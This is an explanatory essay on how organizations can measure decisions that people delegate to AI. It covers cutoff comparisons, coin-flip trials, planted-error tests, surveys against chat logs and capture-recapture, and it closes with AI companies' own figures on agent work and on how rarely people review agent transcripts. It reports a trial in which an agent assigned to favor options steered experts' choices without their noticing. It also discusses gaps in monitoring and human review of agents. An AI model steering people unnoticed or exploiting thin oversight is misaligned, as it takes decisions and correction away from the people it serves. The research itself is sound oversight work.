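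Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff could also show whether a credit score like SCHUFA's decides loans or merely matches the bank's own view of the applicants. If a bank accepted nearly everyone just above the cutoff and refused nearly everyone just below it, its underwriters' judgment could hardly explain the difference.

The comparison has several weaknesses. It measures influence only near the cutoff, where cases are close and people have most reason to defer, so the 25% may not apply to defendants who score 20 or 95. It can also miss influence entirely, because a judge who ignores the recommendation but follows the score will release slightly fewer people at each step, with no jump at 60. Other rules may change at the same point. For example, if judges have to write a justification before releasing anyone who scores 60 or more, part of the jump may come from their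 wish to avoid paperwork. And if the staff who fill in the questionnaire know where the cutoff is, they can lower the score of a defendant they like from 60 to 59, so that the groups on either side of the cutoff are no longer alike.

Changes to the software offer another natural experiment. In 2014, according to ProPublica, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would lead the company to turn down more than 17,800 such claims a year, saving roughly $2.4 million, and they then added it. Although this was a forecast rather than a count of actual denials, the officials believed they could predict thousands of decisions that doctors would sign from an edit to a list. An outside researcher comparing actual denials before and after such a change would have to check that nothing else,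 such as the mix of patients, changed in the same months.

### Setting the recommendation by coin flip

Researchers get the clearest answer when they assign the recommendation at random, because then nothing about the case can explain both the advice and the decision. Experimenters did this long before chatbots existed. The Transmitter describes a study that gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed students', and they largely denied this while the students admitted it.

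The closest equivalent for AI agents is a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences.

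Each participant spent about an hour working with Claude Code to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory program had helped the member farms, then recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. The analysis involved four choices, such as which measure of productivity to use or whether large farms should count for more than small ones, and each had two defensible options. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The researchers told the agent to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know the agent had been assigned positions.

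On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But 86% is again an agreement rate, and it overstates the influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report I itself, the increase in the probability of choosing an option when the agent favored it, which was 72 percentage points. The two figures are consistent because, if the coin determined 72% of the choices, participants made the other 28% themselves and matched the coin in half of them by chance, which adds 14 points.

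Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that when the agent disagreed with a position participants had already taken, they switched to its side in 60% of cases, 53 points more often than when it agreed with them. Such conflicts were unusual, however. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its view first in 77% of the decisions, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. The hiring manager was in the same situation when she asked a chatbot to choose between two plausible finalists.

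The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's assigned side moved it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The earlier choices seem to have largely determined the conclusion by the time the analysts reached it, though a researcher who had tested only this last step might have concluded that the analysts were still largely in charge. An approver who thinks carefully about the last page of a report may likewise be deciding very little, so influence has to be measured at each step, not only at final approval.

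None of the simpler checks would have detected this. The participants spent an hour on the task, so they would have passed any test based on time. A survey would have done little better, because they remembered most of their choices correctly and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

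The 72-point figure may not apply to ordinary offices. The agent had instructions to take a side on every choice, the data were synthetic, and there was only one task. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and KIberblick notes that almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. However, an agent without such instructions still favored particular options, choosing the same five in 91% of repeated runs.

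*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a larger experiment. Researchers recruited 600 people and asked most of them how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. The experiment found no effect from either kind of advice. This may be because most people already know how generous they want to be, whereas few have firm views on how to weight farms of different sizes. The experiment also compared advice with no advice instead of switching the direction of the advice, so it could have missed opposing effects. If a chatbot persuades one person to give £20 more and another to give £20 less, the average stays the same.

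An employer could run a coin-flip test on its own approvers. Suppose the personnel department takes 200 old vacancies, each with two comparable finalists, and flips a coin for each to decide which finalist the software appears to recommend. If the director approves the first finalist in 92 of the 100 files where that person appears to be recommended, and in 12 of the 100 where the other does, I is 0.80, with a margin of error of about 0.08. Using old files keeps the coin flips from affecting real applicants. But because nothing is at stake, the director may read the files less carefully than live ones, or more carefully if she guesses that she is being tested.

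### When the AI is the better judge

People may defer to an AI because it is better at the job. Suppose the AI is right about 95% of loan applications and a loan officer is right about 80%. Her decisions would be right 80% of the time if she overrode the AI whenever she disagreed, and 95% of the time if she always followed it. If she always followed it, I would equal 1 and the bank would have delegated all its loan decisions to the AI, but those decisions would be better.

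So I measures who decides. To learn whether the decisions became worse, someone has to compare them with what happened afterwards. Such a comparison was impossible by design in Anthropic's trial, because both options were defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that researchers usually define overreliance as accepting wrong advice. That definition doesn't fit questions like these, where there is no wrong advice to accept.

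The evidence on quality is mixed. In the same trial, working with AI seems to have prevented many mistakes. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports serious errors of method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. The group without AI was small, so the true difference could be much smaller.

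In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), twenty professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The more expert participants were more likely to check the agent's work and to leave parts of the test undone. However, participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more. In a study mentioned by The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool, as one would expect if they had begun to defer to a tool that was worse than they were.

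Who decides can matter even when no single decision gets worse. If analysts at fifty organizations follow an agent that nearly always prefers the same options, their fifty reports may agree without being independent opinions. A bank that counts its loan officer as a second check is in a similar position. If the AI makes mistakes in 5% of files and the officer would catch 60% of them by reading carefully, 2% of files remain wrong when she does so and 5% when she simply signs everything. Her signature is on every file in both cases.

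### Planting errors

An organization can measure how many mistakes an approver catches by slipping files with known errors into her normal work, recording which ones she stops, and withdrawing any she misses before they take effect. Regulators already require similar tests in other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gives two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know alongside those of real patients, and face penalties if they fail.

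Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people at AI companies who review what automated monitors flag, although Apollo has planted problems to test the monitors themselves. They propose that companies report how often their staff override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents.

Experiments with ordinary participants suggest that human approvers could do poorly when tested. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions and making sure the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI hardly ever did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people follow the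 advice less and do better, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. The effect of these incentives is a reason to test approvers on live work, where mistakes have consequences, instead of in a training session.

An approver can get a perfect score on a test of planted errors by stopping every obvious mistake, while the AI still settles every close case (I = 1). The hiring manager, for example, would have done well on a test made up of plainly unqualified candidates, yet she let the chatbot choose between two good finalists. Only a coin-flip test, or a cutoff that happens to fall among the close cases, would reveal that the AI was settling them. Organizations also tend to plant errors they have already thought of, which may be easier to spot than the ones an AI makes.

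The scores probably also overstate how well reviewers normally perform, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors when she is alert to a test and 40% otherwise. If rumors of a test put her on alert for 60% of the planted files, she will catch 70% of them (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%), well above her normal 40%. Airport screeners always know they may be tested, because planted weapons are a regular part of the job. That may be good for security, but it makes their scores a poor guide to how people perform in jobs where nobody plants anything.

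An organization has to plant errors rarely to keep reviewers from expecting a test, so it learns slowly how well they detect errors. If a reviewer catches 21 of 30 planted errors, her true detection rate could be from about 51% to 85%. Getting even that rough estimate takes seven months at one planted file a week.

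## Comparing and combining the estimates

Researchers have seldom tried more than one of these methods on the same kind of people. The most useful comparison comes from Prolific, an unusual workplace where researchers pay people to take part in online studies. Workers there can easily let a chatbot answer the questions for them. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked some workers directly whether they did this, asked others indirectly, and checked the chat histories of a third group.

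The survey, run in July 2026, covered 2,500 workers in the US, the UK and Canada. About 500 said whether they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool "to help complete a Prolific study". The other 2,000 took part in a list experiment. Each of them counted how many statements on two lists were true of them, and one of the lists included a statement about using AI in this way. Every respondent therefore contributed to two estimates. Partly for this reason, the margin of error was about ±4.5 percentage points, half of what a single list typically gives with that many people.

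The third group was 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier study. They now also supplied their Prolific records, which showed when they had started and finished each task. A classifier used the ChatGPT messages they had sent during each task to assess whether the output had answered a question or materially contributed to an answer.

| Measure | Result |
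|---|---|
| Workers who said they had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
| The same, estimated from the list experiment | 14.2% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with at least one assisted submission | 68.4% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with help on at least 2% of their submissions | 13.5% |
| Share of the weekly users' 712,930 submissions that were assisted | 1.0% |

The estimates from the direct question and the list experiment did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Both differed much more from the estimate based on the chat histories.

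### How much of the gap is real

In a follow-up survey, about 63% of workers said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If the 408 donors were typical of these weekly users, about 43% of all workers (63% × 68.4%) had used it on a study. That would be a minimum, because it assumes that nobody who uses ChatGPT less often had done so, and it is three to four times what the two surveys found.

The donors may not have been typical, though. Of the 2,884 people who qualified for the earlier study, 767 donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later supplied their Prolific records. The people who dropped out at the second step used ChatGPT about as much as those who stayed, which is reassuring, but that comparison doesn't cover the 2,117 who never donated a history. If they had more to hide, 68.4% is too low. It could also be too high, because the donors were very experienced. They averaged about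 1,750 submissions each in the data, so they had many chances to use a chatbot at least once.

The survey and the classifier also defined help differently. The classifier counted a submission as assisted even if the study had told people to use ChatGPT, which a worker might not think of as getting help. It also counted output that the worker may have read and ignored. But it could have missed help from other chatbots, because 76.5% of the donors used another one more than once a month and Sehgal and colleagues had no histories from those services.

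Classifier errors are a more serious problem, because they accumulate in an "ever" figure. The donors sent ChatGPT messages during 12,564 tasks, and the classifier marked 7,100 of these as assisted. In a check of 100 such tasks, it disagreed with a human reader on 12. Suppose half of these disagreements were false flags and about half of the 100 tasks were really unassisted. The false-positive rate would then be 12%, which implies about 750 false flags across the 12,564 tasks. Even if the classifier had missed no true cases, removing those flags would lower the share of assisted submissions only from 1.0% to 0.9%. But 750 false flags average about two for each of the 325 workers who sent any message during a task, and a single one is enough to include a worker in the 68.4%.

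These errors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Even at the top of the list experiment's range, 18.7% of all workers, fewer than 30% of weekly users would ever have used ChatGPT on a study, which is less than half the share found in the histories. The surveys probably missed a good deal of real use, though the factor of three or four is uncertain.

Fear of being caught probably explains only part of the gap, since the list experiment protected people from exposure and raised the estimate by only about three points. Forgetting is a simpler explanation, because the workers with any assisted submissions, leaving aside the 21 heaviest users, had about ten each, spread over as much as three years. The 13.5% who had help on at least 2% of their submissions would make up about 8.5% of all workers, not far from the 11.3% who said yes. Many people may have understood the question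 as asking whether they did this regularly.

Self-reports can be much closer to the records when people have permission and the event is recent. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave a random group of students ChatGPT accounts and permission to use AI for a learning task. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to the account records and by 60.9 points according to the students. Self-reported use also varies with the task. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of workers on a large crowdsourcing platform said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions, three times the share who said yes to the broader question on Prolific.

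### The same people at 68% and at 1%

More than two-thirds of the donors had used ChatGPT on a study, but it contributed to only 1% of their submissions over the same period. A platform would use the first figure to estimate how many of its workers have ever used a chatbot on a study. A scientist estimating how much of her data came from a chatbot would need the second.

Neither figure describes a typical worker. The top 5% of donors, 21 people, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate falls from 1.0% to 0.4%. A sample of 20 workers has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of including none of the heaviest users, and its estimate would then probably be less than half the true rate.

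The low rate also depends on the kind of work. Most Prolific tasks are short, and asking a chatbot may take longer than clicking an answer. A manager choosing between two finalists has more to gain from asking, so the 1% rate can't be applied to offices. Approval did little to reveal the practice in these studies, and that is probably true in offices too. The researchers who ran the studies paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same share as for unassisted ones. Among submissions where the donated messages showed an explicit ban on AI, 60 had a payment decision, and the researchers paid for all of them.

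### Decisions people don't remember handing over

A smaller study, *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), compares logs with self-reports about decisions themselves. The researchers asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude to rank the roles in which they used AI for personal questions. As a "decision-maker", for example, the AI chose a course of action for them, while as a "strategist" it only laid out the options. The participants then donated their chat histories, about 140,000 messages dating back as far as December 2022, and a classifier sorted the messages into the same roles.

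Participants ranked decision-maker third, but it was the most common role in their messages. Helping them weigh considerations without giving a verdict ranked second, but was the second least common role in their messages. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most common role.

These people were about to share their chat histories, so they had little reason to lie. They may have understood the roles differently from the classifier, which agreed with human readers on 72% to 74% of messages. But 92% accepted the results as an accurate description of their use, and two-thirds expressed surprise. One wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI."

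The participants were an unusual group, because Cheng and colleagues recruited people who already used AI for personal matters, and only 52 of the 139 who qualified finished. Like other chat logs, their histories don't show whether they followed the AI's advice.

### Setting bounds

Most organizations that try to measure AI use rely on a single source. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes a survey at a software organization that collected 98 usable records from eleven teams and one other respondent. A staff member conducted the interviews, there were no logs to check the answers against, and nobody knew how many people had declined. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell how much the interviewer's position influenced the answers.

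Before combining estimates from several sources, it helps to write down whether each is likely to be too high or too low. Suppose an insurance company's staff decided 10,000 claims last month. They are allowed to ask the company chatbot for advice but must make the decisions themselves. The company wants to know how many of those claims staff let AI decide, and it has three sources.

| Source | Result | Likely error |
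|---|---|---|
| Survey about the last claim decided | AI settled 8% of claims | Too low, because staff forget or conceal it |
| Company chatbot logs | Staff asked for a recommendation on 25% of claims | Too high where staff ignored the advice, too low where they used private accounts |
| Seeded-error test | Staff passed 50 of 100 wrong recommendations | Too high because careful people miss errors, too low if staff suspected a test |

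There is no reason to expect the errors in the survey and the logs to cancel, so rather than average the two estimates, which would give 16.5%, the company can look for a lower and an upper bound. Ignoring sampling error, the survey gives a lower bound of 8% if nobody falsely claims to have broken the rule.

The seeded-error test, in which the company slips known mistakes into normal work, can provide the upper bound if the mistakes were too subtle for staff to find without working out the claim themselves. Anyone who let the chatbot decide would then have passed every one, so staff can't have delegated more than about half of the claims on which they asked for a recommendation. For the other 75% of claims, the company needs an assumption, for instance that staff delegated them no more often than the claims in the logs. That seems reasonable, since many of them probably involved no AI. The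 overall share of delegated claims is then between 8% and 50%.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had taken a test. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, assumed only that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, and that the tests' error rates lay within a stated range. For New York in early April 2020, these assumptions put the infection rate between 0.8% and 64.5%. They argue that such a range is more informative than a single figure that depends on assumptions nobody can justify.

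A survey can also give an upper bound if the researcher assumes a limit on the share of people who deny having delegated. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) derives bounds of this kind. In the simplest case, if nobody falsely claims to have delegated and at most a share h of those who delegated deny it, the true share is at most R / (1 − h), where R is the reported share. For the insurer, where R is 8%, setting h to one-half gives an upper bound of 16%.

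That limit may be too optimistic. In surveys about government benefits, more than half of recipients sometimes fail to report them, according to *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025). If 43% of Prolific's workers had actually used AI, about 74% of those users denied it when asked directly. The same rate of denial would raise the insurer's upper bound to 31%. The insurer doesn't know which limit applies to its own staff, so it needs to check some of the answers.

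### Correcting the rest with a checked sample

To narrow the range, the insurer can examine a small number of claims thoroughly. It hires an outside researcher, who picks 100 claims at random from the 2,500 in the chatbot logs and another 100 from the remaining 7,500. With the consent of the staff concerned, she goes through the file, the chat history and any private accounts with the person who decided each claim. She concludes that AI settled 30 of the 100 logged claims and 4 of the 100 others. The estimate for the whole month is

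2,500 × 0.30 + 7,500 × 0.04 = 750 + 300 = 1,050 claims

or 10.5%, with a margin of error of roughly 3.7 percentage points. This is much narrower than 8% to 50%, and the researcher looked at only 2% of the claims.

How she draws the sample matters. If she had checked only logged claims, she would have found the 750 and missed the 300 that staff settled with private accounts. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that used AI to search police crash reports for injuries to pregnant women, points out that the way researchers select the cases they check determines which errors they can estimate. The check of the Prolific classifier, for example, couldn't reveal help from other chatbots, because the worker had sent ChatGPT a message during all 100 of the tasks checked.

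When a classifier has already labeled every case, researchers can use a related method called prediction-powered inference. They measure the average difference between the classifier's labels and the correct ones in a random checked sample, then subtract it from the classifier's result for the whole collection. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to calculate a margin of error for the corrected figure that is valid however poor the classifier is, though a poor classifier makes the margin wider. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat the classifier's labels as correct when planning a study will check too few cases.

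Both methods assume that the checked answers are right, which is a strong assumption when the answers are about decisions. The analysts in Anthropic's trial rarely mentioned the agent that had steered them, so an interviewer could easily have missed its influence. For some of the claims, the researcher could instead compare the decisions of staff who see the recommendation with those of staff who don't.

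Refusals are the other weak point. If the staff who decided 40% of the claims declined to take part, the 10.5% would apply only to the other 60% of claims. The overall share could then be anywhere from 6.3%, if those staff never delegated, to 46.3%, if they always did. If they delegated twice as often as the others, it would be 14.7%. Reporting all three figures shows how much the result depends on the staff who refused.

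### Estimating the unseen from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many people are missing from all the available lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, for example, they catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish.

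With lists of people, the formula is

N = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both

Suppose 60 of a company's managers admit in a survey that they have let AI make a decision, chatbot logs show that 80 did, and 48 are in both groups. The logs include 48 of the 60 who admitted it, or 80%. If the logs also include 80% of the managers who delegated a decision but didn't admit it, the total number who delegated is 60 × 80 / 48, or 100.

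The method requires that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. That condition usually fails for hidden delegation, because a manager who is open about it will both use the company chatbot and admit it in a survey. Suppose that besides the 100 managers above, another 300 delegate on their phones and deny it. They appear on neither list, so the formula still gives 100 when the true number is 400. The estimate can also be too high. If managers who avoid the company chatbot are the ones most willing to talk to an outside researcher, few names will appear on both lists.

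Adding more lists doesn't necessarily help. In *Recapture or Precapture?* (2014), Jones, Hickman and colleagues examined English records of people with serious drug problems. About 193,000 people appeared on at least one of three lists, which covered drug treatment, arrests and probation. The lists were not independent, because courts gave probation to some of the people arrested and the justice system referred others to treatment. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. A company would create the same dependence between lists if it sent a survey about AI use to everyone flagged in its logs.

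No statistical test can show which of these models is right, because they differ only in what they assume about people on none of the lists. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) concludes that researchers who can't defend such an assumption should not publish an estimate. Matching two lists also requires names or another identifier, so the survey can't be anonymous. List experiments and crosswise questions can't provide a list to match, because they don't identify anyone who delegated.

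The condition does hold if one of the lists is a random sample. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, describe a design in which researchers add a random sample to an existing list, however unrepresentative that list is. When the list records only positive cases, as chatbot logs would, the estimate is

N = cases on the list + (share of cases among sampled people not on the list) × (number of people not on the list)

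In the example, the logs identify 80 of the 1,000 managers as having delegated. A random sample of 200 managers would include about 16 of those 80 and 184 others. If careful interviews found that 64 of the 184 had delegated, the estimate would be 80 + (64 / 184) × 920, or 400, which matches the true number. Because 320 of the 400 are extrapolated from the random sample, the estimate depends heavily on the accuracy of the interviews. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) recommends drawing the sample only after the monitoring period has ended, so that people don't change their behavior because they know they will be checked.

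### Who agrees to be checked

People often say they would share their data and then don't. In a study of German Facebook users cited by *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), about 80% were willing to donate data, but only a third of those did so, or about 27% of the total. People who trusted the researchers more were more likely to complete the donation. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of the chatbot service Character.AI who interacted with chatbots more intensively were less likely to donate their chats, so donated chats may underrepresent the heaviest use.

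Explaining a study fully may put off the people it needs. When Sehgal and colleagues asked for Prolific records, they didn't tell people they had been selected for their donated ChatGPT histories. The consent form said the researchers might connect the answers to "prior research records" but didn't mention the chats. This approach, which a university ethics board approved, probably reduced the number of people who stayed away because they had something to hide. But some participants may not have realized what the researchers would compare.

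Consent is harder still at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. *Know your data protection rights* (2021), a guide from the British trade union Community, quotes European data-protection authorities who consider employees' consent "unlikely to be freely given". It mentions an exception for voluntary, anonymous surveys that people can decline without consequences. Employers in the UK or the EU will therefore usually need another legal basis for linking logs to survey answers, even if they also ask for permission. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2023), tells employers to have a clear purpose for monitoring, use the least intrusive means and explain the monitoring to workers. Employers must also assess the risks in advance if these are likely to be high.

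Researchers can intrude less by collecting labels instead of conversations. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants received a file containing only the classifier's labels, dates and totals, and could inspect it before deciding whether to share it. The researchers never stored the chats, although the tool sent them to Google's Gemini for labeling. An outside researcher could hold the insurer's linked records and give management only totals for large groups of staff.

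### Using the estimates against individuals

An employer that has linked its logs to names may be tempted to use them to discipline people. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, quotes a labor advocate who warns that employers can build monitoring data into "dossiers" for punishing workers. Under *Recital 162* of the EU's GDPR, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, neither statistical results nor the personal data behind them should support decisions about any particular person. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create obligations, so the company should also promise in writing, before it collects anything, not to use the data for such decisions.

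Punishment would also make the next measurement unreliable. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), 491 people could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had done a counting task. They gained nothing by it, yet on average they destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used AI for every item. Workers who reported that they hadn't used AI lost more than workers whose records showed that they hadn't. If people who admit using AI risk being punished and even honest denials attract suspicion, a survey is unlikely to get candid answers.

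A small number of workers accounted for most of the assisted submissions on Prolific, which makes targeting individuals look attractive. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms look for repeated signs of AI use across each worker's studies. This is safer than acting on a single flag, but a platform that used donated histories for this purpose could not expect many donations afterwards. The insurer has even less reason to target individuals. If it disciplined staff for every claim in its chatbot logs, it would be wrong about 1,750 of the 2,500 claims and would miss the 300 that staff had settled with private accounts.

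## How AI companies measure what they hand to their own agents

The insurer in the last example needed an outside researcher to reconstruct 200 decisions because its logs missed what staff did on private accounts. Companies that build AI have far better records. Agents, programs that carry out whole tasks, now do much of the research on these companies' next models, and company systems log their actions. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026, but each company chose what to count, and very few outsiders have seen the underlying data.

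### Six levels of automation

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic measured the first on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), which Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*.

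The levels just below full autonomy matter most here. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people still make the decisions and combine the parts. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents do most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve the work.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels on the scale, so Anthropic was using its own models to measure how much of its research they were doing.

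By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The underlying change may have been more gradual than the jump from 1% to 26% suggests. Suppose task levels followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 of a level. Raising the average from 3.07 to 3.74, about two-thirds of a level, would then increase the share of tasks at AL4 or above from 1% to 26%. If the average kept rising at the same pace, the share could pass 50% within a few months.

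Errors by the judge are probably not the main problem. If the same model rated the February work, it can't have wrongly promoted many tasks to AL4 then, because it placed almost none there. By August, though, far more tasks lay close to the border, where a judge is most likely to err. The weights are also unknown. If all 378 of the narrowest categories counted equally, fixing a broken test could count as much as choosing the design of the next model.

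The scale also doesn't show how much of a decision was delegated. If a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run is slow and approves the fix it proposes, that is AL4. Whether she delegated the decision depends on whether she would have approved a different fix just as readily, which the level doesn't record. Even work rated AL3 can involve a good deal of delegation. In Anthropic's coin-flip trial, the analysts made every final choice themselves, as they would in a collaboration, but they mostly chose whatever their agent had been assigned to favor.

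### Why agent hours are not decisions

Other company figures measure how much agents work. Pistillo and colleagues, citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), report that in November 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio, with interactive agents working six hours for every hour worked by employees by August.

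These ratios can rise without anyone giving up a decision. A researcher who tests an idea with ten agents instead of one multiplies her agent hours by ten, but she still chooses the idea and judges the result. Pistillo and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran the whole time, they spent the equivalent of 110,000 eight-hour workdays on one question.

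A ratio can also stay low while people delegate their most important decisions. For example, an agent might take ten minutes to recommend whether to release a model, and a tired executive might take one minute to agree.

Even as measures of work, the ratios depend on what a company counts as an agent hour. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a company counted the waiting time, six agent hours would include little more than one hour of work.

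Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. By November the share was above 90%. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A share this close to 100% is also a poor measure of further delegation, because it has little room to rise.

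Anthropic has one figure that comes closer to measuring who decides. Its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But a session counts as a success if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections, and engineers who check less will make fewer corrections. As with override rates, better work and weaker checking push the number in the same direction. Suppose 30% of sessions contain a mistake. If engineers catch every one, the success rate is 70%. If they later catch only half, and the judge overlooks the rest, it rises to 85% with no improvement in the agent. Claude has certainly improved a great deal, so most of the increase may be real.

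The clearest example of delegation in Anthropic's account is an experiment from April 2026. The company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, although the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The division between human and agent decisions is easy to see here because the researchers set it in advance and described it, which is rare in ordinary projects.

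### Fifty transcripts a week

Pistillo and colleagues write that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside AI companies. They infer from OpenAI's own reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding sessions went to a person for review. The figure for Anthropic is much lower.

Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts, or records of agents' sessions, each week. These are one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of them. The weekly total is therefore between

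100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

transcripts, and people review between

50 / 100 million = 0.00005% and 50 / 50 million = 0.0001%

of them. That is one transcript in a million at most. "Less than 0.01%" is correct for Anthropic, but it is at least a hundred times too generous.

These are safety reviews, in which staff look for harmful or unwanted behavior. They don't include engineers reading the code their own agents have just written, which is the most common kind of human checking and probably catches most ordinary mistakes, so the figure doesn't show that people ignore 99.9999% of what agents produce. The count also covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

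It is harder to establish how much checking engineers do. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, according to *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting by the AI news site Bot Mutiny. If non-technical staff are typical, they would read less than half of the output even if they spent all of that time reading (22 / 50 = 44%). Some of the output surely needs no reading, but people must be approving or using a lot of work they haven't looked at closely.

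The share of transcripts that people review is also a poor target. To read 1% of them, Anthropic would have to review 500,000 to a million a week, which would take 2,100 to 4,200 full-time readers at ten minutes per transcript. If the number of agents doubles, the share halves, even if reviewers do the same work and catch just as much.

What the company can learn from the 50 reviews depends on how it picks them. Software filters and summarizes the flags and passes the most worrying to a person. This is a sensible way to find problems, but estimating how common they are among the millions of unflagged transcripts requires a random sample. If reviewers read 3,000 random transcripts and found no problems, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand transcripts contained a problem its reviewers would recognize. At ten minutes each, the reading would take 500 hours.

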